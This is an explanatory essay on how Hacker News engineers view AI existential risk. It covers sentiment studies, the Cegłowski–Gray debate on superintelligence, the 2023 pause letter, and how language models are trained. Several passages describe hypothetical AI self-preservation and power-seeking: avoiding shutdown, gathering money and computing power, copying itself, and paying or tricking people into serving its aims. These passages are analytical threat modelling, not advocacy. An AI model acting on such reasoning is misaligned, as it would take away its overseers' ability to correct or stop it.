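# Skepticism about AI existential risk among engineers on Hacker News

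## What Hacker News is and how its opinion can be measured

Hacker News is a website where users post links to articles, software and research papers, vote on them and argue about them. Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in young technology companies, owns it. Most of the discussion is about computing and the computing business, and a large part of the audience appears to write software for a living. Many commenters are skeptical of the claim that artificial intelligence might end humanity. Some call it marketing. Others see it as a lobbying tactic by large companies that want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or as a misunderstanding of how the software works.

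This skepticism is different from doubt about whether AI is any good, though the two often go together and are easy to confuse. An engineer can use AI systems all day, think them remarkable, and still find talk of extinction silly, while another can find them clumsy and overpriced and still worry about what their successors will do.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The basic argument that AI poses one starts with how companies build it. They train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in a situation unlike its training. The same companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including building AI. A system that plans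 well has reason to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. If its goal differs from what people want, and it is better than they are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they may be unable to stop it. Competition between companies and between countries discourages any one of them from waiting until somebody has solved the problem. Skeptics on Hacker News reject different steps of this argument and often call the people who accept it "doomers".

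### How the site works

Anyone with an account can submit a link or a question, and a submission together with the comments under it makes a thread. Readers can upvote a submission, which gives it points. They cannot downvote it. The front page ranks submissions by a score that, according to the list of frequently asked questions published by Hacker News, divides points by a power of the time since submission:

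score = points / age^g

*How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), a reconstruction of the formula from outside, explains that the exponent g is called gravity. If g were 2, a four-hour-old story would need four times as many points as a two-hour-old story to rank beside it.

Besides votes and age, a story's rank depends on user flags, anti-abuse software, weights on particular accounts and websites, moderators' decisions, and software that demotes what the FAQ calls "overheated discussions". The 2013 reconstruction identified a penalty on threads with more comments than votes. This penalty could push down threads about subjects like human extinction, which people may be readier to argue about than to upvote.

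Comments are ranked on the same principle, except that users with enough karma (roughly, the upvotes minus the downvotes on everything they have posted) can also vote them down. The text of a downvoted comment fades. If enough users flag a post, it goes "dead" and disappears from the normal view, though other users can restore it by vouching for it.

Users can upvote a story without agreeing with it. The FAQ asks them to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, and stories have no downvote button. A reader who thinks an article is nonsense can ignore it, flag it if it breaks the guidelines, or criticize it in the comments. An essay that predicts the end of the world can therefore collect hundreds of points even when commenters ridicule it.

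The chief moderator is Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang". Hacker News users welcomed Tom Howard ("tomhow") as an official moderator alongside him in April 2025. Gackle has described his power over the site as slight. Discourse Meta's *The Lonely Work of Moderating Hacker News* reproduces his 2019 remarks to The New Yorker, in which he said that software changes had not solved contentious disputes but that repeatedly talking to individual users seemed to help.

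Y Combinator also links Hacker News to Sam Altman, who was the firm's president from 2014 to 2019 and is now chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In September 2015, about ten weeks before he and others announced the founding of OpenAI, Altman moved Hacker News out of Y Combinator's investment branch and made it an autonomous unit (Altman, 2015, *Two HN Announcements*). Gackle was to run its engineering and moderation and report directly to Altman, but could go to Y Combinator's board of overseers instead. Altman added that he did not plan to be very involved.

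Y Combinator still pays for the site. In return, its companies get job advertisements and launch announcements on the front page, and its founders see one another's names in orange. According to the FAQ, the team is editorially independent, and moderators step in less when a Y Combinator company is the topic. This is the site's own account, but comments about Altman show little sign that he is protected. In one 2025 thread, a commenter listed Altman's grandest statements about AI and called him a charlatan.

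### Who reads and who writes

Little is known about the readers of Hacker News. Around 2020 the moderator dang estimated the audience at about five million people a month, and said the site deliberately avoids tracking them closely and can count little beyond accounts and internet addresses. About three years later dang gave the same monthly figure and put daily activity at perhaps 10 million page views, 1,300 submissions and 13,000 comments.

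Those numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of readers who comment. Thirteen thousand comments a day is about 390,000 a month. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than 8 percent of the monthly readers would have commented. The true share must be much lower, because regulars write many comments each. The comments about AI therefore come from a small minority of readers.

Hacker News readers are less concentrated in Silicon Valley than the site's reputation suggests. In figures from about 2018, dang put 5 to 14 percent of users in Silicon Valley, 32 to 56 percent in the United States, and 28 to 35 percent in Europe. The ranges are wide because they depend on who counts as a user, for instance whether only logged-in people do. He gave no breakdown by occupation, so the idea that opinion on the site represents engineers is only an inference, though a fair one, from what people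 discuss there and how they describe their jobs.

A growing share of Hacker News submissions is about AI. beekthos (2026), in *Show HN: How much of Hacker News is AI?*, found that 14.4 percent of new submissions in 2026 had "AI" as a separate word in the title, up from 10.9 percent in 2025. With a wider set of terms, including the names of models and companies, the share was 21.9 percent. The monthly figure first passed 1 percent in October 2016 and 5 percent in February 2023.

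### Studies of mood

Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal, made the best-known attempt to measure sentiment about AI on Hacker News. He posted it to the site in August 2025 as *When did AI take over Hacker News?*, and it received 308 points. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he used 24,910 posts that had reached the site's top ten between 1 January 2019 and 15 August 2025. FAUN.dev's digest of his results, *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini labelled the posts.

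The number of AI posts rose from 39 in the first quarter of 2019 to 89 in the last quarter of 2022, 174 in the next quarter, and 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025. The last figure looks high. If the 24,910 top posts were spread evenly, there would be about ten a day, and 337 in 46 days would be about 70% of them. A commenter who regularly counted the AI stories in the top ten said there were usually four to six. The model may have classified too many posts as AI posts.

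Perkel found that 27 percent of the AI posts in the first quarter of 2025 were negative in tone, rising to 36 percent in the second quarter and 42 percent in the unfinished third. The last figure was the highest since ChatGPT appeared. The rise was part of a wider decline in opinion of AI that year. Even in the third quarter, negative posts were a minority, and FAUN.dev reports that 52 percent of posts over the whole period were positive.

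Hacker News users who discussed the study questioned its sentiment labels. Perkel had cited an essay as an example of a "pretty negative" post. It asked readers not to accept the future promised by AI's promoters as inevitable, and several commenters who had read it thought it fair, or at most ambivalent. Another commenter suspected the opposite error because, in their experience, ChatGPT tends to find positive sentiment in nuanced text that a person would call negative overall. If the labeller's bias stayed the same across the years, the rise from 27 to 42 percent is better evidence than either number alone, because a steady bias shifts every quarter by a similar amount and leaves the direction of change intact.

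Philipp Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* (2026) examined 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments on all subjects, not only AI, and classed nearly 65 percent as negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, 27 percent more than the average of 28 for all posts. That overall average includes the negative posts, so the gap between them and the rest is wider. If 65 percent of the posts averaged 35.6 points, the other 35 percent averaged about 14.

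Dubach acknowledges that his classifier may lean negative, though the skew persisted across six different models. He does not claim that negativity earns points, since a controversial subject may attract both criticism and votes. "Negative" in his data includes criticism of a technology, doubt about a company's announcement and annoyance with a programming interface. He writes that most of it is substantive and not abusive.

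Averages also hide how few stories get much attention. In a separate archive of 297,000 items from December 2025, which Dubach described in a post preserved by the reader site frontpage, the bottom 80 percent of posts received less than a tenth of all upvotes, and the points a post gathered per hour in its first two hours strongly predicted its final score. The people who look at new submissions in those two hours strongly influence what others take to be the mood of the site.

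A third study, *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025), found friendlier reactions. It collected 2,195 stories from May 2022 to May 2024 that linked to AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, along with 4,476 direct comments. Most of the stories were neutral in tone, and among the comments that took a side, positive ones outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years. The posters were mostly sharing free software, which invites more goodwill than a corporate announcement does. The result shows how much measured opinion depends on which threads are counted, but it doesn't refute Dubach.

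The same researchers tested how well software can judge tone on Hacker News. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and their agreement on comments was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four language models scored 0.76 out of 1 against the labels the two settled on. BERT, an older and smaller model, scored 0.60 on comments even after training on examples from the site. Dubach takes his main results from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, so a fair number of his individual labels are probably wrong.

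### Why the site seems hostile to everyone

Gackle has long argued that impressions of the site are even less reliable than the classifiers. Replying to a user who found it hostile to AI, he wrote that Hacker News is divided on most contested subjects, and that what readers notice depends on what they dislike. In his account, people who like AI notice attacks on it more often than praise, and the attacks also affect them more strongly. A few such comments, sometimes only one or two, are enough to create a lasting impression. People who dislike AI become equally sure, by the same process, that the site is against them.

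He thinks the design makes this worse. Twitter sorts people by whom they follow and Reddit by topic, so users of both spend much of their time among people who agree with them. Everyone on Hacker News reads the same threads, so they keep encountering people who disagree.

The user was not persuaded. He said he had been a zealot for TypeScript, a programming language, when it was controversial, and nobody had questioned his ability as an engineer for liking it. People who praised AI tools, he said, were now told that their work was embarrassing or fit for an intern. Gackle answered that more people feel more strongly about AI than about TypeScript, and that he would expect, on his account, more friction where feelings are stronger.

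The thread on Perkel's study fits Gackle's description fairly well. One commenter complained that influential users flag anything critical of big technology companies, another that AI's promoters attack even the mildest doubt, and a third told the complainers to go elsewhere. But Gackle's argument explains only why both camps feel outnumbered. They would feel that way whether the site were split evenly or eighty to twenty, so the argument can't be used to work out the actual split. It applies equally to a researcher who reads a few hundred comments and forms a sense of what "Hacker News thinks".

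### Nobody has asked about extinction

Even if every label in these studies were correct, the labels would not show how many users believe that AI could kill everyone, because people can approve or disapprove of AI whether or not they believe that. An article warning that the next generation of models may escape human control is negative about AI, and so is an article arguing that the models are overpriced toys and the warnings are advertising. A classifier gives both the same label, although their writers disagree about the risk. An engineer's delighted report on what an AI tool built over a weekend counts as positive, whatever the engineer thinks about AI's long-term dangers.

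One example is the commenter who called Altman a charlatan. He listed several of Altman's statements, including the remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and dismissed them all as nonsense from a man with something to sell. His comment would ordinarily count as hostile to AI, but part of that hostility is toward the prediction of doom. Another user in the thread proposed reading Perkel's "negative" as "doomerist" and his "positive" as its boosterish opposite, which would have classified this commenter as a doomer.

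Posts are also an imperfect guide to what Hacker News users think. Perkel labelled posts that reached the top ten, and many of those link to articles by outsiders who may never have used the site. Their ranking shows what readers thought was worth a vote. Outerbounds' *350M Tokens Don't Lie* gets closer to readers' views because it scored comments as well as posts, by topic and on a scale from 0 to 9, for threads between January 2020 and June 2023. Like Perkel's labels, its scores measure how people felt about a topic, not what they expected to happen.

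A poll could measure users' opinions directly, and Hacker News has a feature for posting one. There appears to be no published poll of its users on how likely human extinction from AI is, and no survey on the question with a representative sample of working software engineers. A quick poll on the site would only reflect the views of users who noticed it and cared enough to answer. A good poll would have to reach readers who never comment, and include separate questions about how capable they expect AI to become and whether they think it could end humanity.

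## Before ChatGPT: superintelligence as a belief of clever people

In the mid-2010s, when the most impressive AI systems played board games and recognized photographs, Hacker News users were arguing about whether AI could end humanity. They usually started from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if people built a machine far better than themselves at almost every kind of thinking. Such a machine might redesign itself to be cleverer still, and since software is easy to copy, there might soon be many of them. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, the investor Ian Hogarth highlights a further step in the argument, that one project could accelerate past all the others and become dominant. People might then be unable to correct the dominant machine if its goals had no place for them.

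Bostrom's book drew on older ideas. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, his contribution was to apply the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academia. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more comprehensive than any earlier work on the subject.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which he wrote while running Y Combinator, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone. He argued for regulation in a second post, before OpenAI existed and he had a product of his own to regulate.

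Altman's *Technology predictions* lists confident forecasts that turned out wrong. It ends with the opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. He was teasing people who doubted that such a machine was possible at all, a stronger position than doubting that it would kill anyone.

Some Hacker News users took Bostrom seriously. In January 2015, one assured readers that smart people were working on the problem, in a comment included in Hacker News Books, a collection of comments that recommend books. In 2017, a commenter included in a similar collection, HN Books, called *Superintelligence* a must for anyone who wanted to grasp the challenge of AI, then suggested two textbooks for readers who wanted to know how modern AI really works. Even an admirer could regard the book as separate from the engineering.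 People who recommend a book usually like it, so these comments can't be used to estimate how many users thought it was nonsense.

### The chain of premises

The best-known attack on Bostrom from within the software business came from Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The text is on his website as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He said that he wanted to vaccinate his audience against the argument, and began by setting out six premises that it needs:

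1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law puts humans at the top.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without years of relearning.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

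If all six hold, a machine that reaches human-level intelligence no longer needs people to design its successor. It improves itself repeatedly until it reaches some natural limit, perhaps far above human intelligence. It can then persuade people to give it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection. Cegłowski's example was a robot built to tell jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, it spends two days making itself funnier, and on Monday they and then everyone else die laughing.

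The most thorough reply is *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which Matthew Gray wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk Bostrom described. Gray thought Cegłowski's summary was good but corrected its last premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would be useful for many different goals, not that every intelligent machine would pursue it.

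Cegłowski's list also leaves out two claims that the argument needs: that greater intelligence brings power over the world, and that a very intelligent machine could have goals indifferent to people. Philosophers call the second claim the orthogonality thesis, and the usual example is a machine that turns everything, including human bodies, into paper clips. Cegłowski brings in both claims when he describes the disaster, and several of his objections concern them.

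### Whether intelligence is one thing

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean humanlike reasoning, a gift for language, insight into people, accurate prediction or skill at designing AI, depending on who uses the term. He especially distrusts the comparison to processor speed, which implies that any sufficiently intelligent mind could imitate a less intelligent one. He argues that nobody knows whether intelligence can keep increasing. Human intelligence might be a tradeoff, and a much smarter being might be crippled by despair.

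Gray answers that the argument still holds without the word. People are better than mice at making submarines, particle accelerators and drugs, though they didn't evolve to make any of these, so some problem-solving ability must carry over from one field to another. This answers the complaint about definitions but leaves open how far such ability can rise above the human level. The danger may not depend on that. In thoughtpeddler's *Superintelligence* (2026), a thread in which readers returned to the talk ten years later, a Hacker News user argued that human-level intelligence would be enough if a machine could copy itself with all its knowledge and pass on perfectly whatever it learned.

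### Whether intelligence gives power

Cegłowski argues that greater intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however long he studied cats. An AI on a server would likewise have to get what it wanted by talking, because it would have no body. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence would have made no difference. Cegłowski also cites the Australian soldiers who tried to wipe out emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

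Gray thinks an internet connection is enough of a body for an AI. Software can already trade shares, and an AI could send email, rent computing power, copy itself and hire staff. If it needed to move a cat, it could pay someone to do it. People are also easier to influence with words than cats are, since they take jobs, follow chains of reasoning and give in to blackmail. He adds that the cleverer side tends to gain over repeated encounters, as people did with rats, which they once fought with clubs and now control with poison and birth control.

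Several users in the 2026 thread also discussed the cat. One observed that owners do get their cats into carriers, and that a person can move even a tiger by drugging its food, a plan no tiger could conceive. Another replied that these were brute-force methods and so proved Cegłowski's point. But drugging a tiger requires knowing that sedatives exist and where to buy them. If using tools counts as brute force, people have so much force because they are intelligent, and a machine could acquire tools in the same way. In another thread, *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, a user made the related point that he could not predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves but would still expect Kasparov to win.

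Cegłowski has a better argument than the one about the cat. He says that worriers treat intelligence as a property of single minds, but much of what people can do depends on their whole civilization. In his example, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. Gray answers that a machine need not resemble a lone genius, because a rack of servers could hold villages of Einsteins who instantly share every new skill with one another.

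That solves the shortage of minds, but the villages of Einsteins would still need electricity, replacement chips and the people who supply both, so they could not safely dispose of humanity until machines could do that work. This dependence might not protect anyone for long, because an AI connected to the world economy, unlike someone on a desert island, could pay or trick people into building what it lacked. The argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt a slow loss of control.

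### Whether a machine could improve itself quickly

Cegłowski also doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen. A person cannot become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it, because brains are too interconnected, and artificial minds may be too. The AI that worked in 2016 did so because engineers trained fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, and a trained network had no obvious part that anyone could adjust to make it cleverer. Children need years among other people before they can think well, and a young AI might have to learn at the same pace.

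The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had already debated whether one AI could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world, first in a long series of blog posts and again in person in 2011. Gray sides with Yudkowsky. He says that a person who discovers a better kind of neuron cannot install it, but a program that finds a faster way to do its own arithmetic can patch itself and restart.

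Machines can also pool experience. Gray imagines a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years:

20 × 250 × 20 = 100,000 visits

Gray estimates that Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its records would have roughly 50,000 years of medical experience. This is a strong reply to the comparison with childhood, but a weaker one to the point about data, because the system would be learning from records that people had already produced. Gray also concedes that Cegłowski may be right that current methods would not lead to runaway self-improvement, but says this is no reason to put off safety research.

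The speed still matters a great deal to him. At the end of his reply, he lists the beliefs whose loss would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski, including the belief that self-improvement could double a machine's abilities in closer to weeks than years. Users in the 2026 thread challenged that belief. One wrote that an AI told to build a hundred better versions of itself would run out of computing power because it would have to train and test them all. Another thought self-improvement was unnecessary because a ridiculous amount of money would be enough. If that user is right, Cegłowski could be right about self-improvement and superintelligent machines would still arrive, but more slowly, giving people longer to notice and correct mistakes.

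There is also an older technical doubt about how much any mind could achieve. As some problems grow, the number of possibilities grows too quickly for any realistic increase in computing power to keep up. In tmfi's thread *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a user answered that many problems that are intractable in the worst case are much easier in the average case. The same user was more puzzled that robots were still so bad at handling objects in untidy places, something any animal can do.

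### What a machine would want

Cegłowski does not believe in the paper-clip machine. He says complex minds probably have complex motives, so the machine might prefer to write poems about paper clips. He also says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Gray offers a company as a counterexample, since it can plan elaborately while aiming only to maximize its value. The roommate does show that intelligence can exist without ambition, but businesses have little reason to pay for an AI that lacks ambition.

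Another of Cegłowski's objections works against him. He says engineers cannot build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming a perfect and permanent morality into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. This is a reason to distrust the proposed remedy, but it will alarm anyone who already fears that such a machine might arrive. Gray agrees that nobody should attempt perfection, and would rather have machines with limited tasks that people can correct.

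### A religion for programmers

In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski turns from the premises to the people who believe them. He imagines strangers in robes who come to your door and spend an hour proving to you that a UFO is on its way. You can take the "inside view" and judge their arguments, or take the "outside view" and conclude from the robes and the remote compound that they are a cult, even if you can't say where the proof goes wrong.

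He thinks that belief in superintelligence looks like a religion from outside. Believers expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being that will be either kind or merciless. They say that time is short and that they need money. He counts four ways in which they hope to live forever, including uploaded brains and medical nanotechnology. He also finds them grandiose and says that some have begun to act like the machine they fear. His favorite example was Altman, a man entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch.

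Part of the charge of grandiosity is about arithmetic. If an action lowers the chance of extinction by p, and N people could live in the future, the expected number of lives it saves is p × N. If N is 10^24, even a p of 10^-18 gives a million lives, more than almost any ordinary charity could hope to save. Cegłowski is right to distrust this argument, because nobody can estimate a probability that small, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on it. For someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill the eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, without counting future people. To answer that person, a skeptic has to show that 5 percent is too high.

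Gray's main reply to the outside view is that it works equally well against true ideas. Most people who believed they could fly were wrong, so the same reasoning would have wrongly dismissed the Wright brothers. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and telling them apart requires examining their arguments and results. A resemblance to religion is fair grounds for suspicion, particularly for a reader with no time to study the details, but it doesn't show whether a machine could escape human control.

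Cegłowski includes an objection about evidence among his complaints about believers. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about and nobody can test it. Gray admits that not being able to test it is a huge problem, but answers that when an experiment could kill everyone, people have to rely more on argument than they would like.

Cegłowski's practical fear was that the idea distracted powerful people from harm that AI was already doing, above all through surveillance. Gray thought that attention to one danger would draw attention to the others, but neither of them offered evidence.

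### How Hacker News received the talk

The talk spread quickly in December 2016. Nat Torkington recommended it to O'Reilly's technical readers in *Four short links* (2016), and Boing Boing (2016) quoted it approvingly the same day. A commenter on a forum where many people worry about AI reported that the talk had passed 800 points on Hacker News, and another had the impression that the Hacker News discussion was mostly critical of it. The Hacker News moderator dang later counted 580 comments.

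One reader's impression of 580 comments is weak evidence. It does go against the bias dang describes, since someone who worried about AI would have been more likely to remember the mockery of worriers. The high score doesn't contradict the reader's impression, because an upvote doesn't always mean agreement.

Users posted the talk to the site again in 2018, when it drew 248 comments, and in June 2026, when it got 114 points in about six hours. Users in 2026 were divided. One had often referred people to it when they talked about AGI, and liked its warning against imagining AI as the God of the Bible. Another said he had only heard the comparison with God from skeptics, and that most people who expected AGI imagined a chess computer that could also do other kinds of thinking. Several thought Cegłowski explained the case for worry well but answered it badly.

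Disliking the talk did not mean believing in doom. The user who went through its objections one by one, and dismissed nearly all of them as irrelevant, began by saying that he was not an AI alarmist. Others thought the idea of a sudden takeover was silly but feared propaganda, homemade weapons, or what companies and governments would do with the technology. The skepticism that people associate with the ChatGPT years was already on the site by 2016, and so were users who found the talk, its most popular statement, unconvincing.

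## The pause letter of March 2023 and the argument from how language models work

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from new technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most powerful language model available, about two weeks earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on one quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety rules, checked by outside experts, that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

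The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, along with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization, so people could sign without believing in extinction. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a colleague who had long been skeptical of AI doom and signed anyway. The colleague complained that researchers had started writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, and then a new model made the papers obsolete.

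Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power", though capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips used to train it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and explained that the institute did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. Size is easier to measure than power, but OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, so other labs could not have known whether their models were over the limit.

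The list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute's letter was unreliable at first. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, noticed that it included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. The final count was 31,810, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. The leading labs did not pause, but the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited government action since the letter, including hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

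Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI founder, thought the institute was asking for too little and did not sign. In TIME that week, he argued that the real trouble would begin once AI became smarter than people, and that a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centers. In a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* (2023), he also wrote that if people held work on AGI to the standards of engineering rigor for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, they would shut the whole field down the next day.

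### How the letter and the article went down

Two Hacker News discussions of Yudkowsky's article in 2023 had about twice as many comments as points. A later thread preserved by frontpage links to both, one with 219 points and 404 comments and the other with 36 points and 79 comments. According to the 2013 reconstruction of the ranking formula, this pattern brought a penalty. The counts don't show how many commenters agreed with him.

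When someone posted the article again in 2025, it got only a handful of replies. One user called Yudkowsky the best hype man AI could have. Another wanted to end AI forever rather than pause it, and described its development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Two others thought it was too late to stop. The user who wrote the longest comment asked why people already living with the threat of nuclear war, neo-fascism and natural disasters should care about one more danger, and also complained that Yudkowsky's remedy was not radical enough.

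People who took the risk seriously also had doubts about the pause. In the LessWrong discussion of the Future of Life Institute's letter, one reader argued that OpenAI would lose six months of its lead, leaving several labs nearly level and more willing to cut corners. Another replied that this would happen only if OpenAI's rivals could keep going, and that enforcement was feasible in 2023 because so few companies could train a model of that size. A third declined to sign because he knew of no safety test that could meet the standard of reasonable doubt, within six months or at all.

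Software people elsewhere were just as divided. Diomidis Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accepted that job losses, misinformation and loss of control were real risks, but suspected that the letter would mainly give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up. In *Interesting Re* (2023), a mailing list thread from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, one member dismissed the letter as "nothing but hype" and recommended a critique by the linguist Emily Bender. Another member answered that such critiques had become activism, and that comparing language models to parrots was deeply misleading.

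That last disagreement is about what a language model is. A programmer who thinks it only predicts text has a reason to dismiss the danger without considering anyone's motives or the practicalities of a pause.

### Predicting the next word

A language model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model chooses among tens of thousands of them. Suppose the text is "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", and only three words are possible:

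| Next word | Probability early in training | Probability later |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Dallas | 0.2 | 0.03 |

In the training text the next word is "Austin". The training program measures the model's error, or loss, by the probability p that it gave to the correct word:

loss = −ln p

Early in training the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The program then calculates how a small change to each of the model's billions of internal numbers would affect the loss, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many such steps on many texts, the probability of "Austin" rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to about 0.11. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. Training uses only the text and these corrections, without a separate definition of a capital.

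A chatbot writes everything one token, roughly a word, at a time. Ordinary software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### What happens after prediction

Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, and either a person, another model or an automatic test gives it a score, called a reward. The training program adjusts the internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Suppose a model asked for a piece of code produces a version that passes the tests 20 percent of the time. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, its average reward is:

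0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Training raises that average. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they are no longer estimates of what a human author would have written next and are closer to a strategy for getting a high score. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the original predictions, so the trained model keeps much of the original's style and knowledge.

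The last addition is a loop that lets the model use tools. A program sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use. When the model's output contains a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and requests the next output, repeating this until the model signals that the task is done. If someone connects a model to a company's servers this way, the commands it writes have the same effects as commands typed by an employee. At the end of March 2023, a developer released AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in such a loop. It often got stuck repeating itself, but the design was already public when Hacker News users were arguing about the letter.

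### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the case for dismissing the danger runs roughly as follows:

1. People train a language model to predict text.
2. A system trained to predict text learns only which words tend to follow which.
3. A system that has learned only this has no goals.
4. A system with no goals cannot threaten anyone, except as a tool in a person's hands.
5. So a language model cannot threaten humanity.

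The argument appeals to people who know how the training works, and most of what they know is true. Their intuition about software may add to its appeal. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on newspaper articles, social media posts, and interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. It describes recurring disputes over whether experts design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from massive scaling, and over whether the result is a passive tool or more like a mind. Programmers mostly work with designed software, where reading the code is a good way to find out what a program will do. A language model's readable code describes the training and the arithmetic, but its behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

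The claim that language models are trained to predict text was already incomplete in 2023, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback before releasing it. An engineer could fairly reply at the time that this was a small addition to a text predictor. That reply is less fair for a model that has spent much of its training solving problems and completing tasks for reward.

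### What a predictor learns

The weakest step is the inference from the training objective to what the model has learned. The loss measures only how good the prediction was. Many internal mechanisms could produce the same prediction, and training favors any that reduces the loss. A model could give "Austin" a high probability because it has memorized the sentence. It could also represent the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas, which would help with thousands of sentences it has never encountered. An engineer can't tell which of these has happened from the formula for the loss and would have to examine the model's internals.

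Kenneth Li and colleagues had done this on a small scale before the pause letter. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model still built a representation of the board. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity as if a disc on one square had changed color, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

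In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes a sentence much like the one about Dallas. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable idea, and followed how one feature influenced another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer, because the replacement would not have produced "Sacramento" if the model had only memorized the sentence.

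The same team tested for planning by asking the model to write rhyming couplets. A model that considers only the next word might write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The model still produced one word at a time, but a word several steps ahead influenced the words before it.

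*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also studied the same model, examining how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, yet it kept an internal count of the characters in the current line and compared this with the width of the earlier lines. Here too, learning to predict an ordinary feature of text had produced an internal mechanism for measuring it.

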